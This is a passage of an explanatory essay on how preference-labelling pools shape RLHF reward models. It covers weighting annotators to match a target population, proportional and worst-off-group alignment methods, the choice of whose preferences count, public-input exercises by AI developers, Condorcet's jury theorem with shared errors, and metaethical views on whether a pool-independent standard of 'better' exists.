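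$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies weighting to annotators. In its example, two thirds of the pool are type A and one third are type B, but the population is evenly split. Type A annotators therefore get a weight of 0.75 (a half divided by two thirds), and type B annotators get 1.5 (a half divided by one third). Only the ratio of the weights matters, and 1.5 is twice 0.75, so the developer can include each type A label once in the training data and each type B label twice.

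In a reward model, the weights can also go straight into the loss:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x_i,a_i)-r_\theta(x_i,b_i))}\right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the annotator who labeled pair $i$. The scores still follow the Borda count, but now for a pool with different proportions. In the earlier example where the two groups who disagree about the mother's move split 70–30 among a chatbot's users but 60–40 on the recruiting platform, weights of 1.17 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2 restore the users' proportions. Response A then comes first, as it would if the users did the labeling. (If some annotators label more than others, $S_s$ has to be the group's share of the labels rather than of the people.)

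### A test with simulated annotators

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgments of whether it was offensive. If a share $p$ of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, a simulated type A annotator called it offensive with probability $p-\beta$ and a type B annotator with probability $p+\beta$, both limited to between 0 and 1. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.3 and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on four sets of simulated labels. The last column of the table follows from this set-up.

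| Pool | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 6 | $p$ |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | $p-\beta/3$ |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 | $p-\beta/2$ |
| Skewed, then weighted | 6 | 3, each used twice | $p$ |

The skewed pools produced models with worse calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities were further from the share of people who had called a tweet offensive. This error grew with $\beta$, and weighting removed almost all of it. But the skew hardly affected the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no verdicts. At $\beta=0.2$, the skew lowers the expected share by less than 7 percentage points, which reverses the majority's verdict only on tweets that are already close to an even split.

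A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the preferred response could therefore overlook a skewed pool. The skew would still affect the chatbot, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two responses' scores as well as its direction. If a population is evenly split between two responses, the gap should be zero, but a pool with this skew at $\beta=0.2$ would produce a gap of 0.27.

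The results for hate speech were unclear. For middling values of $\beta$, the even pool produced worse calibration than the skewed ones. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of the simulation and the rarity of the label, which annotators had applied in only about 17% of cases. The even pool may have been put at a direct disadvantage by the design. If no real annotator called a tweet hateful, the probability that a type A annotator does so stays at zero, since it cannot go lower, but type B annotators still call it hateful with probability $\beta$. An even pool then averages $\beta/2$, more than either skewed pool, and the researchers' formula compares this with the original share of zero. When they used only tweets with an original share between 40% and 60%, where this cannot happen, the even and weighted pools seemed to do better for hate speech too.

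This test was favorable to weighting because the annotators differed only by type and the researchers knew each annotator's type. The researchers also trained classifiers rather than reward models, and generated each dataset only once.

### What weighting cannot repair

Copying labels adds no information. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for weighting surveys, give a standard formula for the loss of precision:

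$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The result is the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise as the weighted ones. In the simulation, copying turned nine labels per tweet into twelve, but the twelve were only as precise as eight.

The loss can be far greater when a group is nearly absent. If a group makes up 20% of a population but supplies only 5 of a pool's 1,000 annotators, each of the five gets a weight of 40, while everyone else gets about 0.8. The effective sample size falls to 116, and if one of the five chooses differently, the result can move by 4 percentage points. More than half of the world's people live in Asia outside the Middle East, but Kirk and colleagues found only 32 eligible workers there on Prolific. For a pool to match the world's population, each of those workers would have to represent about 140 million people.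 Developers can cap large weights, but then the group is under-represented again.

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the pool, because there are no responses from that group to weight. No PRISM participant reported living in India, China or Nigeria, so weighting cannot make that dataset represent people there. A developer could use participants from other countries in place of the missing ones, but would have to assume that both groups have the same preferences. As Sarig and colleagues point out, a survey of people in the United States probably cannot represent Canadians, however much the researchers know about the respondents.

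Using more traits makes small and empty groups more common. Two genders, six age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education already make 240 combinations. A common alternative, raking, adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time and repeats until all the totals match. It needs only the population's total for each trait, but the combinations can still be wrong. For example, a pool could have the right weight on women and on older people but too little weight on older women.

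Weighting also fails if recruits differ from other people in their own group. Suppose half of a population is under 45. Among these younger people 60% prefer response A, but only 30% of the older ones do, so A has 45% support overall. On the recruiting platform 80% of workers are under 45, and the older workers have tastes closer to those of the young: 50% of them prefer A. Without weights, A wins 58% of the labels. Weighting by age lowers this to 55%, and the reward model still ranks A first although most of the population prefers B. The remaining error is

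$$\sum_s P_s\left(p_s^{\text{pool}}-p_s\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the share of group $s$ that prefers A, and $p_s^{\text{pool}}$ is the same share among the group's recruits. Weighting can even increase the error. If 90% of the older workers preferred A, its share would rise from 66% to 75%.

Weighting removes the error only if, among people who share the traits used in weighting, whether someone takes part is unrelated to how they would answer. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Sarig and colleagues cite research suggesting that *The Literary Digest*'s poll went wrong mainly because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their ballots. If that was true within each income group, weighting by income would not have corrected the poll.

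There is some evidence of a similar problem with AI. In an update on its grant program for democratic input, OpenAI reported that some teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about models' behavior in general. An older person on an online platform may therefore rate chatbots differently from someone of the same age who has never joined one. Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide.

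The traits also have to predict the labels. Because demographics usually predict labels weakly, weighting by age or race may change the scores very little. Attitudes predict labels better, but a census doesn't record them. To weight by attitudes, the developer would need a good survey of the population and truthful answers to the same questions from the annotators. Eckman and colleagues recommend researching, before collecting any data, which traits affect both people's labels and their willingness to label.

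### Estimating the groups from the comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method called population-proportional alignment that does not require the developer to know anyone's traits. They group people by their favorite response, and use the comparisons to limit how large each group could be. Someone whose favorite is A picks it in every comparison, so the share of people whose favorite is A cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any rival. In general, the upper limit for response $i$ is

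$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

and the chatbot gives each response with a probability in proportion to its limit, $\pi_i=u_i/\sum_j u_j$.

In the example of the mother's move, 60% of the pool is in group 1, and the lowest win rates of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. These add up to 1 and equal the true shares, so the chatbot gives response A 60% of the time and B 40%. Ordinary RLHF without a penalty would train it to give B every time.

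The limits aren't always so exact. If half the pool ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Each limit is then 0.5, and the chatbot gives each response a third of the time, including B, which is nobody's favorite. But a pool split between B, A, C and C, A, B would produce the same comparisons, so no method that uses only these data can identify which response to leave out. In both pools, each group gets two thirds of its proportional share, and Kim and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee more when there are three responses.

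Their theory also assumes that each person has a fixed ranking. If everyone prefers A to B but 10% of the labels are random clicks, B wins 5% of the comparisons. The chatbot would then give B 5% of the time, even though nobody prefers it.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With ordinary RLHF, the recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite was never recommended. With the proportional method, the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share, but the win rate fell to 60%. The trade-off was smaller when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer in different styles, using labels from GPT-4.1. The worst-served group got 50% of its share with the proportional method and 38% with DPO, at nearly equal win rates of 84.0% and 84.8%.

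Giving each response as often as users prefer it also means that users get their favorite less often on average, because the chatbot has no information about which group a user belongs to. If users split 60–40 between preferring A and B, always giving A would give 60% of them their favorite response. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% would do so only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), but both groups would sometimes get their favorite.

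The shares that Kim and colleagues estimate are those of the annotator pool, so their method does not correct coverage error.

Other methods protect the group that a model serves worst, whatever its size. Kim and colleagues cite *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. If $U_g(\pi)$ is how satisfied group $g$ is with chatbot $\pi$, the two aims are

$$\max_\pi \sum_g P_g\,U_g(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \min_g U_g(\pi)$$

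with population weights on the left and protection of the worst-off on the right. Say that group 1 rates A at 80 and B at 60, while group 2 rates A at 40 and B at 70. If group 1 makes up 90% of the population, A has the higher average, 76 to 61. Protecting the worst-off group favors B, because its lowest rating is 60 and A's is 40. The choice would still be B if group 2 were one person in a thousand. (Lerner and colleagues' ensemble is a compromise, with one vote for each group.)

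If the developer trains the model to protect the worst-off group, errors in the population shares don't matter. But the developer usually has to know who belongs to which group, and the way people are divided into groups can decide the outcome. A few careless annotators could also steer the whole model if they made up most of a small group. This approach also doesn't protect people who are missing from the pool.

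If a good survey exists, a developer can train a language model directly on the population's answers. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* with a small Llama model and Pew survey questions. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. However, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

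### Whose shares should the weights match?

To calculate a group's weight, a developer needs the group's share of some population, and so has to choose which population to use. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims to represent people's differing preferences has to state whose preferences define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed on or near this subject, only 29 met their criteria for specifying both whose preferences counted and what the model should do when people disagree.

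The choice of population can matter more than the labels do. The table below shows a pool split evenly between the two groups who disagree about the mother's move, weighted to match five populations with invented shares of each group.

| Target population | Group 1's share | Weights of groups 1 and 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's users | 70% | 1.4 and 0.6 | A |
| Citizens of the developer's country | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | B |
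| Everyone affected, including users' parents | 50% | 1 and 1 | B |
| Family counselors | 80% | 1.6 and 0.4 | A |
| Humanity | 35% | 0.7 and 1.3 | B |

Political philosophers have long argued over a similar question, who should belong to the electorate, which they call the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that a democracy cannot settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote on it. A developer who asked annotators whom to include in the pool would have the same difficulty.

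One proposal is to include everyone a decision affects, a principle Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970). It would give the mother in the example a say even if she has never used a chatbot. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, a parent might have a lot at stake in a child's decision but no right to influence the advice the child asks for.

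Robert Goodin pointed out a further difficulty in 2007. Who is affected depends on what the electorate decides, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. He concluded that the principle, followed consistently, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. For a developer, "everyone affected" would then mean all of humanity, most of whom its recruiters can't reach.

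Other philosophers would include only people whom a decision binds, as a law binds a country's residents. On this view, citizens have a strong claim to decide the laws that govern chatbots, but a weaker claim to decide how a chatbot behaves, because they can refuse to use it. A job applicant screened by an AI system would have a stronger claim over how that system behaves, because applicants can't refuse so easily.

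One reason to weight a pool to match users is that they know what they asked for and live with the answer. But they are a self-selected part of the public. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in private, and these heavy users were more often young, male, urban and college-educated. The choice between users and citizens would make little difference on other questions, such as whether the government should be involved in AI, which 74% of heavy users and 71% of the public wanted.

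The public might also prefer to leave some decisions to experts. In the same survey, 43% said they trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 15% trusted AI companies. But people who trust experts about the safety of a technology might not want them to judge replies about their families.

Some people also propose consulting all of humanity. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. Both proposals are about governing AI, not labeling preferences, but they suggest another way to recruit annotators. Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually choose whom to invite by lottery, so they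 can reach people who would never register on a labeling platform. People can still decline, so some self-selection remains.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right pool depends on what the annotators are there to do. They may extend the designers' judgment, applying it to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority, deciding how the system should behave because they represent the people it will affect.

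In the earlier example, a screening test raised group 1's share of the pool from 50% to about 77% because group 1 agreed with the researchers more often. Whether this shift is a defect depends on the annotators' role.

| Role | Is the screened pool acceptable? | Would weighting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Yes, the test selected people who judge as the designers do | No, it would bring back disagreement with the designers |
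| Giving evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose | Yes, if the test selected for knowledge | Only if an under-represented group knows something the others don't |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | No, it overstates group 1's support | Yes, if the recruits are typical of their groups |
| Exercising authority | No, the designers removed people for disagreeing with them | It would correct the proportions but not the selection |

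Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its researchers. On that reading, complaints that the contractors did not represent the public are misplaced. One could still object that a product with a billion users should not extend the judgment of a few researchers, but that concerns the role OpenAI chose for its contractors, and weighting their labels differently would not resolve it.

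Anthropic's early data fit the evidence role better, because its researchers let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 people produced most of the labels. That may not matter much if the labels are evidence about which answers are accurate, but it makes them weak evidence about what Americans want, and weighting could not make 20 people a good sample of the country.

Even for questions of fact, Coyne sees a reason to recruit different kinds of people, since people outside a particular situation may not foresee how a response could harm someone in it. The pool would then need variety rather than proportions that match the population. A few wheelchair users might be enough to notice that travel advice is dangerous for people like them, even if their ratings get no extra weight.

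The requirements are strictest when annotators are treated as having authority. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature" and argues that they have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer accepts their decisions as binding. Coyne allows that weighting by group might be appropriate here too. But when five annotators each have a weight of 40, it is hard to see what gives them the right to decide for a fifth of the population, even if their labels are the best available estimate of what that fifth wants. The theory also leaves open the boundary problem of who counts as the public, which someone must decide before annotators can represent it.

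Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone. People who know the subject should judge whether a dose is correct, and a representative sample should report what a community finds offensive. Coyne favors letting the public decide political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Developers would therefore need separate labels, and often separate pools, for each kind of question.

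An ordinary preference label mixes these questions. One reply about the mother's move might be warmer, but give the wrong cost for home care and take a side on family duty. The annotator gives a single verdict on all three. Weights that suit family duty would then also give some people more influence over the facts. Separate labels would solve this, but someone would still have to decide how much each label should count in the final score. Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle it.

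### What developers have asked the public

Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, to help write rules for a chatbot. They could vote on existing rules or propose new ones, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements, although the software identified two groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles, some of which overlapped with the company's own principles.

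Researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

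Anthropic has since replaced that constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors as authors, and thank colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. In Coyne's terms, a developer that writes its own principles extends its own judgment, although reviewers may supply evidence.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses rather than write rules. About a third lived in the US, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on which people were likely to disagree. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model it had told to apply its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time.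 Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI's ranking model, GPT-5 Thinking, had already learned from human preference data, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect preferences that participants shared with earlier annotators. OpenAI also selected the prompts, which limited what participants could disagree about.

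OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. In its internal review, it weighed the participants' preferences against risks they had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political persuasion. It did not show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized their own views in them. OpenAI did this partly to make its decisions about models' behavior more legitimate, but participants could only give evidence and had no power to bind the company.

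OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five core values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), so some of the wording that participants influenced may no longer be in it.

Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans reached far more people than either of these exercises. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states, large or small, and weighted the results by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity to match the US population aged 16 and over. The reported margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 people, roughly half as many, would give. All the respondents came from an online panel, so weighting could not add people who don't use the internet.

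The survey asked about hopes, fears and regulation, not how a chatbot should respond. Anthropic relates the results to its policy proposals on safety testing and the economic effects of AI, but does not announce any change to Claude because of them.

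## Is there a value behind the labels that does not depend on who was asked?

Weighting the labels well can make a reward model estimate what a chosen population prefers, but that population may not prefer the better response. A company that trains a chatbot on preference labels wants the chatbot's medical advice to be sound and its replies to be kind, not merely popular. Soundness and kindness are pool-independent values if the standard for them would stay the same no matter whom the company asked.

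### From popular to better

With enough labels, a reward model learns a fact about the annotator pool, such as the share that prefers one response to another. Proving this requires no assumptions about values. To conclude that the preferred response is also better, a developer must also assume that the annotators are all trying to detect the same standard, that each succeeds more often than chance, and that their errors are independent enough to cancel out.

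Whether this premise makes sense depends partly on the instructions. Coyne, who treats evidence as one of the roles annotators can have, points out that people asked only which response they prefer may not be giving evidence about anything. People are much more likely to be wrong about which response gives safer advice than about which one they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Until someone settles which question people are answering, there is no correct answer for a majority to find.

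If the premise holds, a large pool can be far more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the argument, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of annotators judge which of two responses is better, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

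If each annotator is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. As the pool grows, the share of correct answers gets closer to 60%, so a wrong majority becomes very unlikely. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a larger pool makes the majority less reliable, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

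The theorem doesn't help a developer find out whether the annotators are right more than half the time. For a question about a drug dose, the developer can check their answers against a pharmacology reference. For a question about family duty, somebody has to write the answer key, and that person's moral judgment becomes the standard. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors this way, using its researchers' own answers as the key.

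Anthropic's researchers reasoned similarly about their early data. Coyne quotes their hope that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking of individual labels. But the crowd was small, since about 20 people produced most of those labels.

Even when Condorcet's premises hold, a reward model's scores don't measure how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose 61 of 101 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, each annotator is right 60% of the time, and A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. Each label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each label for B divides them by 1.5. The 21 extra labels for A bring the odds to about 5,000 to 1. The reward model's score gap between A and B is 0.42, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1. The gap would be the same if a million people had split in the same proportion. Coyne therefore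 suggests that a majority verdict may suit questions of fact, while the share of votes suits questions about what a community believes.

The Borda rule can also produce a wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. In the example of the mother's move, with 60% of the pool in group 1, suppose the majority's order (A, B, C) is also the true one. The annotators are then right at least 60% of the time on every pair, but the reward model still ranks B first.

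### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several shared causes, including the same evidence, the same language and concepts, and distracting conditions such as noise or heat. Annotators also share the developer's instructions, and many share a religion or a school system. Recruiting at random doesn't remove these influences, because a random sample of people who share a bias will share it too.

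Suppose 61 of the 101 annotators grew up in the same tradition, whose answer to each question is right 60% of the time. Each of them adopts that answer half the time and otherwise judges independently, with 60% accuracy. The other 40 always judge independently, with the same accuracy. Every annotator is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only about 62% of the time, compared with 98% if all 101 judged independently. When the tradition's answer is wrong, enough annotators adopt it that the majority is nearly always wrong too. If only 11 of the 101 came from that tradition, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. A mixed pool can therefore provide better evidence even about a standard that is the same for everyone.

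*Voting in Search of the Public Good* presents versions of the theorem in which people need to be only slightly better than chance on average. They must still vote on their own best judgment rather than with a bloc.

Shared evidence also limits what a pool of annotators can find out. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes usually depend on the evidence before them rather than directly on the truth. The same applies to annotators judging a response that contains a convincing but invented statistic. Adding annotators may make the interpretation of the text more reliable, but they all see the same false number.

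Dietrich (2008) concluded that the two premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, competence and independence, are not justified at the same time. Annotators' errors might be independent if we consider only questions on which the shared influences are the same. But some of those influences are misleading, and on those questions annotators are no longer better than chance, which violates the competence premise.

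A later version of the theorem allows for misleading influences, as long as helpful ones are at least as common. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on the 80% of questions where shared influences help, and 30% of the time on the other 20%. A single annotator is then right 62% of the time overall. Taking a majority vote of 101 annotators raises accuracy to about 80%, but even a million annotators would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

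Nobody knows where that ceiling is for preference labels. Davani and colleagues found that people from the same region disagreed about offensive comments nearly as much as people from different regions, which suggests that much of the variation is individual. This is only partly reassuring, because even a slight shared bias can decide a large vote. If 10,001 annotators are each right 49% of the time and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

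### Two theories that predict the same labels

When groups label the same responses differently, a moral realist can explain the difference as bias. On this view, one response really is better, and at least one group has trouble recognizing it. An anti-realist can explain the difference by the groups' different attitudes, without assuming there is a fact about which response is better.

Let $v$ be how much better A really is than B, on the scale of the reward model's scores, and let $b_g$ be the bias of group $g$. For the anti-realist, let $t_g$ be the strength of the group's attitude in favor of A. With the Bradley–Terry curve $\sigma$, the two theories predict that the share of the group choosing A is

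$$\sigma(v+b_g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(t_g)$$

These are equal whenever $t_g=v+b_g$. For any set of attitudes $t_g$, a realist can choose any value of $v$ and adjust the biases $b_g$ to fit. For example, if 70% of northern annotators and 40% of southern ones choose A, all four theories in the table predict these shares, apart from rounding.

| Theory | A's real advantage over B | Northerners | Southerners |
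|---|---|---|---|
| Realist who thinks A is better | 0.85 | No bias | Bias of −1.25 |
| Realist who thinks B is better | −0.41 | Bias of +1.25 | No bias |
| Realist who thinks they are equally good | 0 | Bias of +0.85 | Bias of −0.41 |
| Anti-realist | None | Attitude of +0.85 | Attitude of −0.41 |

More labels would measure the 70% and 40% more precisely, and a different mix of northerners and southerners would change the pool's average, but neither would help us choose between the theories. Label frequencies therefore can't show whether there is a value that doesn't depend on the pool, or which response it favors if there is one.

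If two thermometers disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong, but we can test both in ice water, where the temperature is known. Some labels can be checked in a similar way. For example, doctors can find out whether a dose harmed patients. But annotators who disagree about how much adult children owe their parents may not accept any common test.

A developer could collect other evidence, such as whether the groups move closer together when they have more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) explains that objectivists usually trace moral disagreement to factual or logical mistakes caused by influences such as prejudice, ideology and self-interest. They would expect many disagreements to shrink as people corrected those mistakes. But an anti-realist would also expect people's attitudes to change when they learned,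 for example, that a practice causes lasting harm. If the gap remained, a realist could blame a more stubborn bias, while a relativist could call the disagreement faultless, meaning that neither side was mistaken.

A reward model's training data doesn't show which theory is right, but that doesn't make the theories equally plausible. Philosophers compare how well they explain moral reasoning, moral progress and the rest of what we know about the world.

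### When the estimate changes but the value does not

An estimate can vary with the people asked even when the thing it estimates does not, so a score that changes with the pool doesn't show that what is better changes too. *The Literary Digest* would have published a different forecast of the 1936 election if it had mailed ballots to other people, but the election result didn't depend on its mailing list.

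The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that deep moral disagreement between societies would not by itself show that moral truth is relative to a society. A relativist would also have to argue that people cannot resolve the disagreement rationally, and that relativism explains this better than skepticism or the view that moral judgments are neither true nor false.

The failure of this inference isn't evidence for a value independent of the pool, because here, unlike in the election, there may be nothing further to estimate. If every pool of annotators gave the same answer, a common standard would be a natural explanation, so disagreement between pools weakens one argument for such a value. Pools that disagree can't all reliably detect the same standard, and the developer needs a reason to trust one over another.

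A reply's value can also depend on people's attitudes without depending on which annotators were asked. Whether a reply comforts a grieving user depends entirely on how that user feels. A thousand annotators could be wrong about it, and replacing them would not change whether the user felt comforted.

For the same reason, the jury theorem doesn't require moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on jury theorems gives the example of constructivism, the view that people in a society create moral facts together. Annotators could be right or wrong about those facts, as long as the society had established them before anyone voted.

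### Replacing annotators until cruelty wins

An extreme case shows how the main theories of ethics treat a change of annotators. A user asks what to do about a younger brother who stammers. Response A recommends patience, while response B recommends mocking him until he cries, because it's funny. In an ordinary pool, 95% of annotators prefer A, so A scores 2.94 higher. The developer then replaces the annotators one at a time with people who enjoy cruelty, until 95% prefer B and B scores 2.94 higher. The reward model has estimated each pool's preferences correctly, but the mockery would hurt the boy just as much in both cases.

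A moral realist would say that mocking him is just as wrong as before and that the new annotators are bad at recognizing it. The realist then has to explain how anyone recognizes moral truths. In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), the realist answers that we know them by reason, as we know mathematics. His opponent replies that a swindler may reason perfectly well and lack only honesty and conscience. If that is right, testing annotators' knowledge and logic would not be enough to exclude the cruel ones.

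*Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines relativism as the denial that there is a single true morality. Relativists usually tie moral truth to a society or its shared commitments. A pool of annotators is not a society, so this view doesn't imply that mockery is right relative to the new pool. Gilbert Harman, for example, argued that judgments about what someone ought to do apply only among people who have implicitly agreed on how to behave. Hiring different annotators doesn't change the agreement that the user and his brother live under.

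If the cruel annotators come from a community whose agreement permits such mockery, then on Harman's view the judgment that they ought to stop might not apply to them, which is an uncomfortable result. Critics reply that an agreement may lack moral authority when some of its members had little power to refuse it, as may well be true of a boy who stammers.

Wong accepts more than one true morality, but not every possible one. He argues that morality has to promote cooperation and allow individuals to flourish, and that human nature therefore limits which moralities can be true. A morality that encouraged people to torment their brothers for fun would probably fail that test. But he could accept that both rankings of the mother's move are right, each relative to a different morality. He distinguishes moralities centered on relationships, which emphasize family and community, from those centered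 on rights, which emphasize individual freedom, and Groups 1 and 2 come close to that contrast.

Relativists also have to identify the group whose standards count. People belong to a nation, a religion and many other groups at once, and the standards of these groups may conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on relativism notes that choosing among them is itself a moral question. If relativists define a society's standards as those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept, critics ask why the group shouldn't include all reasonable and well-informed people. A developer who chooses a target population faces much the same question.

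Subjectivists hold that moral truth is relative to each individual. On a simple version of this view, "mocking him is wrong" is true when said by someone who disapproves of the mockery. The two pools then contain different proportions of people for whom it is true, and the score reflects those proportions. Replacing other annotators doesn't make the mockery right for someone who still disapproves. But if that person's own attitude changes, the theory seems to rule out their having been mistaken, even though people often think their earlier moral views were wrong.

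Expressivists avoid this by denying that a moral judgment reports anyone's attitudes. "Most of this pool approves of mockery" is a report, and someone horrified by the mockery can agree that it is accurate. "Mocking him is wrong" expresses the speaker's opposition to the mockery. An expressivist can therefore accept the report and still call the pool's verdict wrong, without claiming there is a moral fact that the pool missed.

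Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, applies the same reasoning to a change in one's own attitudes. If he came to approve of torture, he might sincerely call it right. But his current view is that this judgment would be misguided, because torture would still cause the pain that makes it wrong. His moral attitude is a response to that pain, not to his having the attitude.

Sinclair also explains why moral words would be useless if their correct use depended only on the speaker. He imagines Freddy, who calls kicking dogs "blad" to express disapproval and counts the word as correct whenever he applies it. If someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy can only answer that he thinks so or that he disapproves, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to agree. "Better" would have the same defect if it meant "whatever this pool picks", because an annotator who wondered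 which response was better could only guess how the others would vote.

*Quasi-Dependence* (Berker, 2020) describes a strategy that the expressivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard share for denying that wrongness depends on attitudes. They take the claim "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean that kicking dogs would not be wrong if we didn't disapprove. They then treat this as a moral claim rather than a theory about morality, and reject it as repugnant because it would excuse kicking dogs if people stopped disapproving of it.

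Berker objects that "because" differs in meaning from a conditional. Suppose an act is required because it maximizes happiness. Then it would not be required if it didn't maximize happiness, and it would not maximize happiness if it weren't required. Both conditionals are true, but it is false that the act maximizes happiness because it is required. Expressivists therefore need a better account of what "because" means in ethics. Berker proposes one based on people's reasons for their attitudes, though he finds a problem with that too. His objection exposes a gap in the theory, but it doesn't show that expressivists must accept that the annotator pool decides what is wrong. Other critics argue that this claim also has a non-moral reading, and that expressivists are committed to it on that reading.

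An expressivist developer who overrules the cruel pool can't justify the decision by pointing to the labels or to a moral fact, and has to defend it with reasons, such as what the mockery does to the boy. One might object that this only sets one attitude against another. When the realist in Blackburn's dialogue asks who is to say which person is right, Blackburn's character replies, "we are!" The character also rejects the idea that each side has its own truth, because that merely avoids deciding.

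### Asking everyone, or only trusting agreement

Having everyone alive label the responses would eliminate coverage error, but the result would still depend on the developer's choices. The developer would have to decide whether to include young children, how to count future generations, and whether to combine the answers by majority vote or by the Borda count. The result would also depend on when people were asked. A worldwide vote on slavery several centuries ago might have gone very differently from one today.

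All of humanity could also be mistaken. Blackburn's dialogue raises the possibility that, if there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in, evolution gave our species mistaken moral beliefs "wholesale and across the board". Asking more people would not correct such an error. Defenders of a universal vote can answer that there is no wider group of people to ask, and that they want a fair decision rather than an infallible one. That is a good answer if annotators are exercising authority, but defenders who give it can no longer use the labels as proof of what is better.

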